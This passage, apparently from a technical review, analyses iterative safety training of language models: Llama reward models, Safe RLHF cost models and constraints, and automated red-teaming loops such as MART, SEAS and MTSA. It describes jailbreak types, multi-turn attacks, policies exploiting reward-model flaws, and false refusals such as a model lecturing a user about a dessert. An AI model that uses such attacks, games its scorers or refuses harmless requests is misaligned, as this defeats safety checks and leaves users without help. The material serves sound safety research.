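Most of the evidence on the progress from V1 to V5 comes from reward models and other language models. Meta compared each version with ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. After V3, Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2 higher in more than half of the comparisons for both safety and helpfulness. Because these reward models might favour the chat model they had been used to train, Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge. Llama 2's lead was smaller under GPT-4, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

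Meta also used reward models to choose which candidates to keep. At each iteration, it first scored candidates with the latest reward models, then had people check the major versions. A flaw in the safety reward model could therefore affect how a version was trained, whether Meta selected it, and how much progress it seemed to have made.

Meta's test of safety training itself has the same problem, because Meta scored the responses with its own reward models. The test compared two intermediate models, one trained with adversarial prompts in its RLHF stage and one without. The model trained with adversarial prompts had higher safety scores, with far fewer near zero, and its helpfulness scores did not fall.

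For the released models, three human raters assessed each response to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, and the majority decided whether it was a safety violation. The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had a violation rate of about 4%, similar to that of Falcon, an open model from another developer. Falcon's answers were typically a sentence or two long, which made them less likely to be harmful but also less helpful. *Llama 2* gives no human-judged violation rates for V1 to V5, so readers cannot tell how much any one round reduced harm.

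### The version that got worse at rhyming

Through V3, Meta fine-tuned each version only on responses sampled from the previous one. Researchers reading the outputs noticed that V3 struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming lines of poetry, even though the model was improving overall.

*Llama 2* does not settle the cause, but refers to research on how networks forget earlier skills. One possible explanation, based on the training procedure, is that few of the V2 responses used to train V3 rhymed well. V3 started from the base model, so it could learn V2's chat skills only from those responses, which the reward model had selected.

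From then on, Meta added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training set. It reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

This result complicates the case for using only the newest data. Meta needed recent responses to keep its reward models accurate on the policy's current outputs, but training the policy on older responses as well preserved skills that the latest version no longer showed reliably. A safe way of handling some rare request could disappear as rhyming did, and a higher average safety score would not reveal the loss. Meta also tried old attacks on new models, which offered some protection, at least against attacks that red-teamers had already found.

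### More safety data, more false refusals

To test whether safety training made the model less useful, Meta trained six models on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples. It varied the amount of safety data from none to the full set of about 100,000 examples. As the amount of safety data grew, the average safety score rose sharply while the average helpfulness score stayed constant.

Researchers who tried the models noticed that those with more safety data answered some questions more cautiously, so they trained a classifier to detect refusals and measured each model's false refusal rate. As safety data increased, the rate rose from 0.006% (one case) to about 0.05% (eight cases) on ordinary helpfulness prompts, and from 15% to 27% on 210 borderline prompts. The borderline prompts were harmless but contained words that often appear in dangerous requests, such as "bomb" for a strong drink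 or "crack" for a Christmas sweet.

The constant helpfulness score was therefore misleading. Eight refusals among some 16,000 ordinary prompts are too few to noticeably change an average, but a user who asks borderline questions would often be refused. The borderline set was small and deliberately difficult, so its 27% false refusal rate does not show how often users would see false refusals in practice.

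One example shows why the safety reward model could not have corrected this. A user asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The model trained without safety data gave a harmless description of the wrong dish, which received a safety score of 0.53. The model trained on all the safety data took the question to be about sex and lectured the user on consent and hygiene, and its answer scored 0.92. If a prompt like this were tagged as risky, PPO would reward the policy for misunderstanding it.

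The six models differ in their amount of safety data and are not successive versions of the chat model, so the experiment doesn't show that false refusals rose from V1 to V5. But it suggests they could rise in any repeated process that keeps adding safety data without also adding harmless prompts that look dangerous.

### Whether Meta kept a separate safety reward model

Meta appears to have dropped the separate safety reward model in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference labels, but only one reward model, "covering different capabilities". In every round, Meta trained that model on all the preference data available at the time and used it for rejection sampling.

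Meta then trained the policy with DPO, mostly using the latest batches of comparisons, which came from the best models of earlier rounds. It had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better.

Meta still used safety labels to train the policy, but now did so by including adversarial prompts in both the fine-tuning examples and the DPO comparisons. It also added borderline prompts to teach the model when to help, which addresses the weakness the Llama 2 experiment had exposed. Meta found that smaller models needed a larger proportion of safety data and that balancing violations against false refusals was harder with these models. The paper doesn't report how much of the single reward model's training data concerned harm.

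Meta also red-teamed Llama 3 and found that requests for disclaimers and warnings raised violation rates when red-teamers combined them with other techniques over several turns. The latest Llama 2 models had largely stopped pairing warnings with harmful content, but attackers could still get Llama 3 to do so.

For deployment, Meta built a separate harm classifier, Llama Guard 3, which can screen both users' prompts and the model's responses. Screening both cut violations in English by 86% relative to Llama 3 alone but roughly doubled false refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* presents the classifier as a filter, not as a source of reward. Used this way, it does not train the policy to exploit its mistakes, although users can still look for those mistakes.

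Reinforcement learning became central again with Llama 4, the newest Llama model listed on Meta's *Llama 4* page. Meta's announcement, quoted in the online notes *llama 4*, describes light fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta made the change because fine-tuning and DPO could constrain the model too much. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent synthesis of Meta's public statements, gives the same sequence. TechTarget reports that Meta also used an automated red-teaming tool, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, throughout training. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, so Meta may have used a harm model again, but the announced sequence doesn't specify what scored harm or how often Meta retrained it.

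## Safe RLHF: three rounds with a retrained cost model

In 2023, Dai and colleagues at Peking University put a small chat model through three rounds of Safe RLHF, training a new cost model in each. They reported the cost model's accuracy and the training settings for every round, whereas *Llama 2* doesn't report how its safety reward model changed from one version to the next. Over the three rounds, the share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Many other things changed along with the cost model, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from retraining it.

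### From Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3

The team started from its own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model that had learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples. Alpaca-7B gave both harmful and harmless answers, sometimes to the same prompt, which made it useful for collecting comparisons and left plenty of room for improvement. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round went as follows:

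1. From round two on, researchers attacked the latest model and added the prompts that worked to the prompt set.
2. The latest model wrote three to six responses to each prompt, at temperatures from almost zero to 1.2.
3. Crowdworkers labelled each response safe or harmful and ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, which reduced disagreement. Six responses to one prompt give 15 pairs.
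4. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and labels, both initialised from LLaMA-7B.
5. It then trained the policy with PPO against both models.

The 14 harm categories include terrorism, child abuse, self-harm, privacy violations, lying, animal abuse and political controversy. A risk in any one category is enough for a "harmful" label, so a crude joke and help with a violent crime get the same label, and only the rankings show degrees of harm.

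Dai and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, whereas Anthropic and Meta had gone back to an earlier model for each new policy. The previous policy also became the reference for the KL penalty, so Beaver-v2's penalty measured its distance from Beaver-v1, and no penalty limited the total drift from Alpaca-7B. Wolf and colleagues' warning about this choice applies here, since unwanted behavior from round one could persist into round three. The main link to the starting model was an extra loss term that kept training the policy on the original Alpaca examples.

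The prompts and labelled pairs changed considerably over the three rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the responses | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 |
| Prompts unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
| Safety prompts already solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety prompts not yet solved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Red-team prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
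| Pairs with two safe responses | 12,811 | 18,786 | 27,639 |
| Pairs with one safe and one harmful response | 4,837 | 5,398 | 3,688 |
| Pairs with two harmful responses | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |

Harmful responses made up 51% of the responses in these pairs in round one, 30% in round two and 11% in round three. Part of the decline reflects the changing mix of prompts. Whatever the cause, 83% of the cost model's pairs in round three contained two safe responses, even though researchers had been looking for prompts that would produce harmful ones.

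### A cost model with a fixed zero

Dai and colleagues build the safe-or-harmful labels into the cost model's loss to fix the zero point that comparisons leave open. If *w* is the more harmful response in a pair and *l* the less harmful one, the cost model minimises the average over all pairs of:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma(C_w - C_l) \;-\; \log\sigma(s_w C_w) \;-\; \log\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

Here *C* is a response's cost, and *s* is +1 if its label is "harmful" and −1 if its label is "safe". σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. The first part of the loss, the ranking term, is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two form the sign term, which shrinks as the costs of harmful responses rise above zero and the costs of safe ones fall below it.

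Suppose the cost model again scores the compliant answer to the serial-killer request at 1.4 and the refusal at −0.6. The total loss is 0.78, of which the ranking term contributes 0.13. If both scores rise by 1, the ranking term stays at 0.13, but the refusal's score is now 0.4, on the wrong side of zero, and the total loss rises to 1.13. Training then pushes the refusal's score back down, while still pushing the compliant answer's score up slightly.

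The sign term is also a kind of comparison. Dai and colleagues imagine a response exactly on the border between safe and harmful and give it a cost of zero. A "harmful" label then means the response was worse than the borderline one, and a "safe" label means it was better. Nobody has to write the borderline response, since the formula uses only its cost.

The sign term made the cost model much better at predicting safety labels. When the team trained an ordinary preference model on the round-one harm rankings, it predicted 69.5% of the rankings but only 55.4% of the safety labels, which is close to guessing. The full cost model predicted 74.47% of the rankings and 95.62% of the labels.

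The team also tried dropping the rankings and using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, but the resulting policy became harmless much less efficiently. A classifier learns whether a response is harmful, but its training labels don't show which of two harmful responses is closer to acceptable. The policy may need that information to improve gradually.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nevertheless recommends training the cost model on absolute safety labels. It argues that ranking can push a safe response's score above zero merely because it is slightly worse than other safe responses. This could happen if a response's many comparisons outweighed its single label, but Dai and colleagues' loss includes both responses' labels in every comparison. When a safe response scores zero, its label pushes the score down by one half, while ranking it as worse than a lower-scoring response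 pushes the score up by less than one half. The net effect is to push the score below zero, although a real network can still score individual responses wrongly.

The paper's other, more serious objection is that the cost model reacts too strongly to trigger words and too little to what a response means. Neither term of the loss prevents this if trigger words predict the labels well.

### A limit on average cost

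Safe RLHF treats helpfulness as the goal and harmlessness as a constraint. Ideally, the policy would earn as much reward as possible while every response it could give had a cost of zero or less. That condition covers far too many possible responses for ordinary reinforcement learning to enforce, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

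*R* is the reward, *x* a prompt, *y* the policy's response, and 𝔼 the average over prompts and responses. The constant *d* limits the average cost to −*d* or lower, so with *d* = 3 it must be −3 or lower. Dai and colleagues describe *d* in their conference talk slides as a way "to overshoot the constraint".

To enforce the limit, the team subtracts the cost from the reward with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. It divides the result by 1 + λ to keep the updates at a similar size. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ by this rule:

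$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \, \lambda \, J_C, \qquad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d$$

*J_C* is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The team estimates *J_C* from a moving average of recent costs. The constant α controls how fast λ changes in response to *J_C*.

For example, suppose λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the limit is −3. If recent responses have an average cost of +2, that average exceeds the limit by 5. The logarithm of λ rises by 0.2, so λ rises to 1.22 and the cost's share of the combined weight goes from 50% to 55%. If the average cost is −5 instead, λ falls to 0.92 and helpfulness counts for more.

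λ's update steps shrink as λ does, so it recovers slowly once it is small. Starting from 0.25, the same violation of 5 raises it only to 0.26. A policy that had stayed within the limit for a long time could become more harmful for a while before the penalty grew large enough to correct it.

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF's adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged the responses. The adjustable weight seems useful, but it enforces only the limit it is given, which applies to the average cost across responses.

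### How an average hides harmful responses

Suppose the limit on average cost is −3 and the policy writes ten responses. Nine are safe and score −4 each, while the tenth is harmful and scores +6. The costs add up to −30, so the average is −3 and the policy meets the limit despite the harmful response.

A negative limit on the average score offers less protection the further safe responses fall below zero. If safe responses score −12, half of all responses can score +6 and the average is still −3.

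The average also affects what the policy learns. Moving a safe response from −4 to −10 lowers the average cost as much as moving a harmful one from +6 to 0. If the cost model gives very low scores to stern refusals, making refusals sterner may be an easier way to lower the average than fixing the remaining harmful answers.

Adding up costs from different prompts is also a problem, because crowdworkers ranked only responses to the same prompt. Their labels set the zero point for every prompt, but they don't directly establish whether a cost of +6 on one prompt is as bad as +6 on another, or how many points of extra safety should offset it.

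Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation", and their measurements show that Beaver-v1 had it. On test prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, the round-one cost model gave Beaver-v1's responses an average score of −12.50, far below the training limit of zero, but 9.4% of the responses scored above zero. On this scale, Beaver-v1 would also have met the later rounds' stricter limit of −3, so that limit alone would not have forced training to correct those responses.

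### Penalising only positive costs

Peng and colleagues propose replacing every negative cost with zero before taking the average. In the ten-response example, the nine safe responses then contribute nothing, and the average is 0.6 instead of −3. The weight on this penalty grows for as long as any sampled response has a positive cost, up to a preset maximum, and it never shrinks:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \min\big(\lambda + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}[\max(C, 0)], \; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

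In each training batch, responses with a cost of zero or less train the policy on helpfulness alone, so it gains nothing from making a safe refusal even safer. Responses with a cost above zero train it on both helpfulness and cost.

To test the method, Peng and colleagues went back to Alpaca-7B and trained it for one round against Dai and colleagues' round-one reward and cost models:

| Policy | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
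|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Beaver-v1 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Rectified policy | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

The same cost model was used to train both of the later policies, so GPT-4's judgements are the better evidence. But GPT-4 mostly rated responses to other prompts, so the large gap between the last two columns doesn't measure how many harmful responses the cost model missed.

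The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the new penalty, because Peng and colleagues used the released Beaver-v1, which was trained with different settings from theirs. They also trained both methods on a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B, and GPT-4 judged 68.60% of the rectified policy's responses safe, compared with 45.91% of the Safe RLHF policy's. But the rectified run again had different settings, with a learning rate 2.5 times as high. The gains are large enough that the new penalty probably helped, though some of the improvement may come from the settings.

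The new penalty depends more on the cost model's zero point than Safe RLHF's average limit does. If a harmful response scores −1, the new method treats it as safe and trains the policy to produce it more often if it is helpful. Safe RLHF's limit would still push the policy to lower that response's cost. An error near zero can therefore remove the new penalty altogether, even though it might matter little for an average.

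### High-confidence limits

A policy can also appear to meet a cost limit by luck, because developers measure its average cost on a finite sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this in two steps. They first train the policy under a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. They then test the policy on held-out prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its true average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy.

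At a 90% confidence level, the method has at most a 10% chance of returning a policy whose true average cost is above the limit. It gives no such guarantee for individual responses. For example, a policy that gives one harmful response in ten, scoring +6, and nine safe ones, each scoring −4.2, has an average cost of −3.18. On 4,000 test prompts, the number used in one of the paper's experiments, the 90% upper bound would be about −3.12. The policy would pass a limit of −3 with high confidence even though 10% of its responses are harmful.

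The guarantee also assumes that prompts after release resemble those used in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have every reason to write prompts that differ. They also trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the sign term, so the safety labels no longer determine where zero falls on the cost scale. A certified average cost of zero or −3 therefore has no clear meaning in terms of harm.

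The experiments support the statistical part of the method. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, no returned policy exceeded a limit of zero, which is consistent with a failure rate below 10%. In a test of five limits from 0 to −12, each tried once, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 test prompts. It judged the new method's response more harmless on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties.

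The later paper *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a policy's costs, rather than only the average, with that of a reference policy. Ideally, the new policy would have a lower cost at every percentile, but the training constraint adds up the improvements and ignores any percentiles that got worse. Large gains among safe responses could therefore hide higher costs among the most harmful ones, unless the developer gives the highest-cost percentiles more weight, which the method allows. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

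All of these repairs start from the cost model's scores, so how well they work depends on how accurate those scores stay as the policy changes.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Dai and colleagues report two kinds of accuracy for each round's cost model. Safety classification accuracy is the share of responses the model scores on the correct side of zero, and ranking accuracy is the share of pairs it orders correctly.

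| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classification accuracy | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| Ranking accuracy | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Regularization (penalty on large scores) | None | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Classification accuracy fell by 11 points after round one and then stayed about level. Each round's cost model was probably tested on different data, most likely labels held out from that round, so the drop may not mean that the model got worse. The paper specifies the test data only for a separate "unified" cost model, which the team trained and tested on a balanced mix of labels from all three rounds. That model correctly classified 85.83% of responses and ranked 70.44% of pairs.

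If so, each column describes a new model tested on new responses. Alpaca-7B had almost no safety training, so many of its harmful answers were probably obvious. Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2 had learned to avoid the obvious ones, and the rest were probably harder to recognise. A later cost model could have been better at judging these responses and still scored lower than the round-one model did on easier ones.

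Even a single column is hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't say whether the team balanced each round's test set between safe and harmful responses. If it did, the round-three cost model's 85.88% accuracy is respectable. But safe responses filled about 89% of the places in the round-three pairs, and on a test set with that mix, labeling every response safe would have been more accurate than the cost model. With round one's mix, the same strategy would have been right only 49% of the time.

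The cost model's ranking accuracy is surprisingly steady. It ranked 74.17% of its test pairs correctly, even though pairs in which both responses were safe dominated Safe RLHF's round-three data. Meta's safety reward model agreed with annotators on only 56.9% of such pairs. Clearer labelling instructions or a test set with a different mix of pairs could explain the difference.

The regularization term makes the limits harder to compare. From round two on, the team penalised the square of each score, which discourages large values, positive or negative. A limit of −3 may therefore have been stricter on the later cost models' scale than on the first one's.

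The figures also don't show whether the old cost model had gone out of date. Like *Llama 2*, *Safe RLHF* doesn't report testing the old model on the new labels, but the team released the data from all three rounds, so other researchers could run that test. It is also unclear whether the round-two and round-three cost models were trained on earlier labels, though the separate unified model suggests that each round's cost model used only its own round's data.

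### Attacks that worked between rounds

Dai and colleagues sorted the successful attacks on the Beaver models into four types:

- **Partial harmfulness:** the model refuses or criticises a harmful request but supplies harmful content in the same response.
- **Scenario assumptions:** the attacker gives the model a role to play or an imaginary situation.
- **Contradictory analysis:** the attacker asks only for the positive side of something harmful.
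- **Complex text command embedding:** the attacker prescribes the wording or format of the answer, or places a harmful instruction among several others.

In partial harmfulness, a response combines a warning with harmful content. Meta's red-teamers also saw this in some Llama 2 models. In one example, Beaver-v1 refused at the beginning and again near the end but gave harmful details in between. Dai and colleagues regard partial harmfulness as an intermediate stage toward a model that is both more helpful and more harmless. They attribute the other three types to language models' general tendency to follow instructions.

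In the paper's examples, Beaver-v3 refuses prompts that worked on earlier versions. These examples are weak evidence that it resists each type of attack in general, because the team added red-team prompts to the training set and kept only 10% of them for evaluation.

The paper reports neither the costs that the round-one cost model gave these responses nor the number of successful attacks of each type. The costs would help explain Beaver-v1's refusal with harmful details. If the cost model gave that response a low cost, then training had encouraged the behaviour, and only a better cost model could have corrected it. If it gave the response a high cost, the cost model was working and Beaver-v1 had been trained too little on such prompts, so new prompts scored by the old cost model might have been enough.

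### Results after three rounds

The team evaluated the models on prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that it had kept out of training, and the reserved red-team prompts. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's as harmful. They and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings. Beaver-v3 gained the following over Alpaca-7B:

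| Judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | +237.98 | +363.86 |
| GPT-4 | +268.31 | +244.91 |

According to the crowdworkers' ratings, Beaver-v3 should win about 80% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on harmlessness and 89% on helpfulness. The harmlessness figure is close to the roughly 77% that the harmful-response rates would give if Beaver-v3 won every comparison in which Alpaca-7B's response was harmful and half of the rest. The crowdworkers' ratings therefore agree with the safety labels, and neither measurement used a cost model.

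Dai and colleagues used the unified reward and cost models to show what each round changed. Round one moved the whole distribution of responses towards lower cost. Round two removed many of the remaining harmful responses. Round three mainly increased reward, while most responses stayed harmless. They attribute this shift to the adjustable weight on cost, which put more emphasis on helpfulness than on reducing harm much further once the policy was safe enough.

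Some of the helpfulness gain may have come after round one. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the round-one reward model gave Beaver-v1 an average score 0.71 lower than Alpaca-7B's, so by this measure the first round made the model slightly less helpful. The measure is imperfect because Beaver-v1 had trained against that same reward model, but over-optimisation would normally inflate its score.

The final harmful-response rate is impressive for a 7-billion-parameter model, but it only measures how Beaver-v3 handled known kinds of attack. The reserved red-team prompts came from attacks on its predecessors, and the paper describes no red-teaming of Beaver-v3 itself. The conversations also had only one turn. The helpfulness evaluation used mostly safety-related prompts, and the team didn't measure false refusals, so Beaver-v3 could have refused more acceptable requests than Alpaca-7B without losing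 much in these comparisons.

### Why retraining cannot take all the credit

Dai and colleagues credit the red-team prompts with helping to make the later models more harmless. That is plausible, but they did not train a version without those prompts. Nor did they train one with the new prompts and the old cost model. Several settings for policy training changed at the same time:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
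|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Weight on the original Alpaca examples | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Starting value of λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Speed at which λ reacts (α) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The batch size also doubled after round one, and the learning rate no longer declined during training. Some of these changes could easily have made the policy safer without any new labels. The Alpaca examples taught the model to follow instructions, and cutting their weight from 8 to 1 left it freer to learn to refuse. The multiplier responded four times as fast to excess cost. Each policy also started from the previous one, so Beaver-v3 had ten passes of training in total, compared with three for Beaver-v1.

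To isolate the effect of relabelling, the team would have had to repeat rounds two and three with the same prompts, settings and amount of training, but with the round-one cost model frozen. If human judges found the resulting policy as harmless as Beaver-v3, the new harm labels would have added little. If the policy's predicted cost kept falling while judges found more harmful responses, that would be direct evidence that the old cost model no longer measured harm reliably.

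The paper's other experiments don't fill this gap. The comparison with conventional RLHF, for instance, used responses from round one, so it tests the value of separate labels for helpfulness and harm, not of repeated rounds. The team also didn't train a policy from Alpaca-7B in one long round against the unified models. Dai and colleagues point out that they needed the intermediate policies to find new attacks and collect labels, so the original project had to proceed in rounds. But once the labels existed, they could have run the single-round version to see whether the rounds mattered.

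A frozen cost model may eventually fail, because the scoring models predict reliably only within a certain range. For this reason, the team evaluated policies from different points in each training run and chose one that had trained enough but was not over-optimised. It did not report how far a policy could train before the round-one cost model became misleading.

Peng and colleagues' result suggests that this point had not arrived by the end of round one. They trained a policy against the frozen round-one cost model, with no new harm labels, and GPT-4 judged 72% of the policy's responses safe, compared with 51% of Beaver-v1's. The first cost model could therefore still help to fix at least some of Beaver-v1's remaining failures, given a different penalty and different settings. The experiment doesn't show whether training against the same cost model could have produced a policy as safe as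 Beaver-v3, because they did not include Beaver-v3 in their comparison.

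## Rounds in which a model does the attacking

People wrote most of the attacks in the rounds described so far, which limited how many a team could collect. A language model can write them instead. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) traces this approach to work from 2022, which trained one language model to attack another and used a toxicity classifier as the reward.

Later systems also use the attacks to repair the model. An attacker model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and automatic scorers judge the answers. Prompts that drew harmful answers help train the attacker, and safe answers help train the target. Developers then update one or both models and begin the next round.

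The four systems below collect new attacks and answers in every round, but none retrains its harm model, so their results show how much repeated rounds can achieve without that retraining.

### MART: both models fine-tuned for four rounds

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started the attacker and the target from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which could follow instructions but had little safety training. They wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts by hand and used 1,700 of them to teach the attacker to turn one malicious prompt into a similar one.

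In each round, the attacker writes variations on the prompts that worked in the previous round. Two reward models, built the same way as Llama 2's, score the target's answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts whose answers score low for safety join the attacker's training set, and the target trains on answers that score high on both measures. The helpfulness score keeps bare refusals out of the target's training set, such as one that scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness.

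By the safety reward model's count, the violation rate fell in every round on both fixed sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written test prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

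In round two, the attacker's new prompts worked slightly more often than in round one, even though the target had improved on the other two sets. By round four, the attacker's prompts worked only 10% of the time, which left too few failures for another round of training. Ge and colleagues think further progress would need other attack methods or human red-teamers. Retraining the attacker helped. When the researchers instead used a fixed model that only saw examples of successful attacks, its prompts worked least often and the target's safety improved least.

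The often-quoted 84.7% reduction comes from the first row of the table, and the model that measured it had also chosen the training data. On the same prompts, human annotators flagged 17.2% of the original model's answers and 8.0% of the final model's, a smaller reduction that the paper gives as 53.7%.

The reward model flagged almost twice as many of the original model's answers as people did, but fewer of the final model's answers than people did. It must have missed at least two in five of the final model's answers that people considered harmful. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but so would a reward model that misses the subtler failures of any fairly safe model. The second explanation has some support, because the reward model also flagged only about half as many answers as people did for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had not been trained against it. On Anthropic's prompts, however,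 it flagged more of the final model's answers than people did (6.9% against 4.9%). Annotators rated only the first and last versions of the trained model, so their labels don't show what each round achieved.

Helpfulness scores fell by 3–4% between rounds one and four on the team's own harmless prompts and barely changed on a public set. These scores also came from a reward model used in training. The paper does not report false refusals.

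### SEAS: a stronger target and a stronger attacker

In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) started the attacker and the target from Llama 3 8B and trained both with DPO for three rounds. In each round, the attacker wrote five prompts from each of 5,000 seeds, and the target answered every prompt five times. Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of the harm classifier Meta built for Llama 3, labelled the 125,000 answers safe or unsafe.

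DPO then trained the attacker to prefer prompts that drew unsafe answers over prompts that did not, and the target to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones to the same prompt. MART's target, by contrast, learns only from good answers. In one of the paper's tests, the violation rate on held-out prompts fell from 62.2% to 21.4% after a round of DPO, but was 67.9% after training only to imitate the safe answers from the same data.

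After three rounds of DPO, the rate on the held-out prompts was 7.0%. But the team also tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target:

| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
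| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The final attacker succeeds against the final target 74% of the time, even though that target resists the original attacker almost completely. A fixed test set would have missed this weakness. The final target had trained on prompts from the round-two attacker, whose success rate fell from 51.5% to 24.9%, but not on the final attacker's prompts.

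Some of the 74% may be false alarms. The attacker had trained with DPO for three rounds on Llama Guard 2's labels, so it could have learned to write prompts that draw harmless answers the classifier marks as unsafe. The paper reports no human check of those labels.

The target can also become too strong for the attacker, as it did in MART, where the attacker eventually found few failures. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trains the attacker on a curriculum first, so that the target does not dominate once joint training begins. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) instead treats safety training as an online game in which the attacker keeps adapting to the target.

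Diao and colleagues also ran a comparison that was missing from Safe RLHF. They trained the original target once on the data from all three rounds. Its violation rate on held-out prompts was 26.8%, compared with 7.0% for the target trained in rounds. The harm classifier was the same in both cases, so training in rounds can help even when the harm model isn't retrained. The reason may simply be that DPO keeps a model close to a reference model, and SEAS updated the reference after each round, which let the target move further from its starting point.

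The rounds did not noticeably damage helpfulness. Scores rose from 7.09 to 7.45 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and from 4.6 to 13.3 on the harder Arena benchmark, although a model trained only on SEAS's general-purpose data did equally well on Arena. On XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that look dangerous and unsafe prompts that resemble them, false refusals stayed about level while refusals of the unsafe prompts increased. The increase is some evidence of greater safety from a judge outside the training loop, GPT-4. On 300 harmless prompts written in the style of attacks, false refusals fell from round to round.

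### MTSA: attacks spread over a conversation

MART and SEAS use single prompts, but an attacker can also spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the loop to conversations of up to five turns. Their attacker, based on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, writes out its reasoning before each message and adapts to the target's previous answer. They used Zephyr and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model as targets and ran three rounds, updating the attacker and the target in each.

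An answer can be harmless by itself and still lead to a harmful one later. MTSA therefore returns to one turn of a conversation and samples two different answers, *r* and *r′*. The attacker and target continue the conversation from each, and a reward model scores the two endings, *R* and *R′*. Training then minimises:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r')}\right] - (R - R')\right)^2$$

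Here π(*r*) is the probability that the target gives answer *r* at that point, and η sets the size of the update. With η = 1 and endings that score 0.8 and 0.3, the loss reaches zero when the odds of *r* over *r′* have grown by a factor of *e*^0.5, about 1.65.

The target trains on scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model that balances harm against helpfulness. The attacker is rewarded for varied messages and for answers that Llama Guard considers unsafe. Both scorers stay fixed, but Guo and colleagues used a separate judge, GPT-4o, to measure harm:

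| Target | Success rate of the final attacker | Violation rate on single prompts | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, before | 74.5% | 24.5% | 28.3% |
| After round 1 | 42.5% | 16.5% | 24.6% |
| After round 2 | 30.5% | 14.0% | 23.5% |
| After round 3 | 23.5% | 11.5% | 23.1% |
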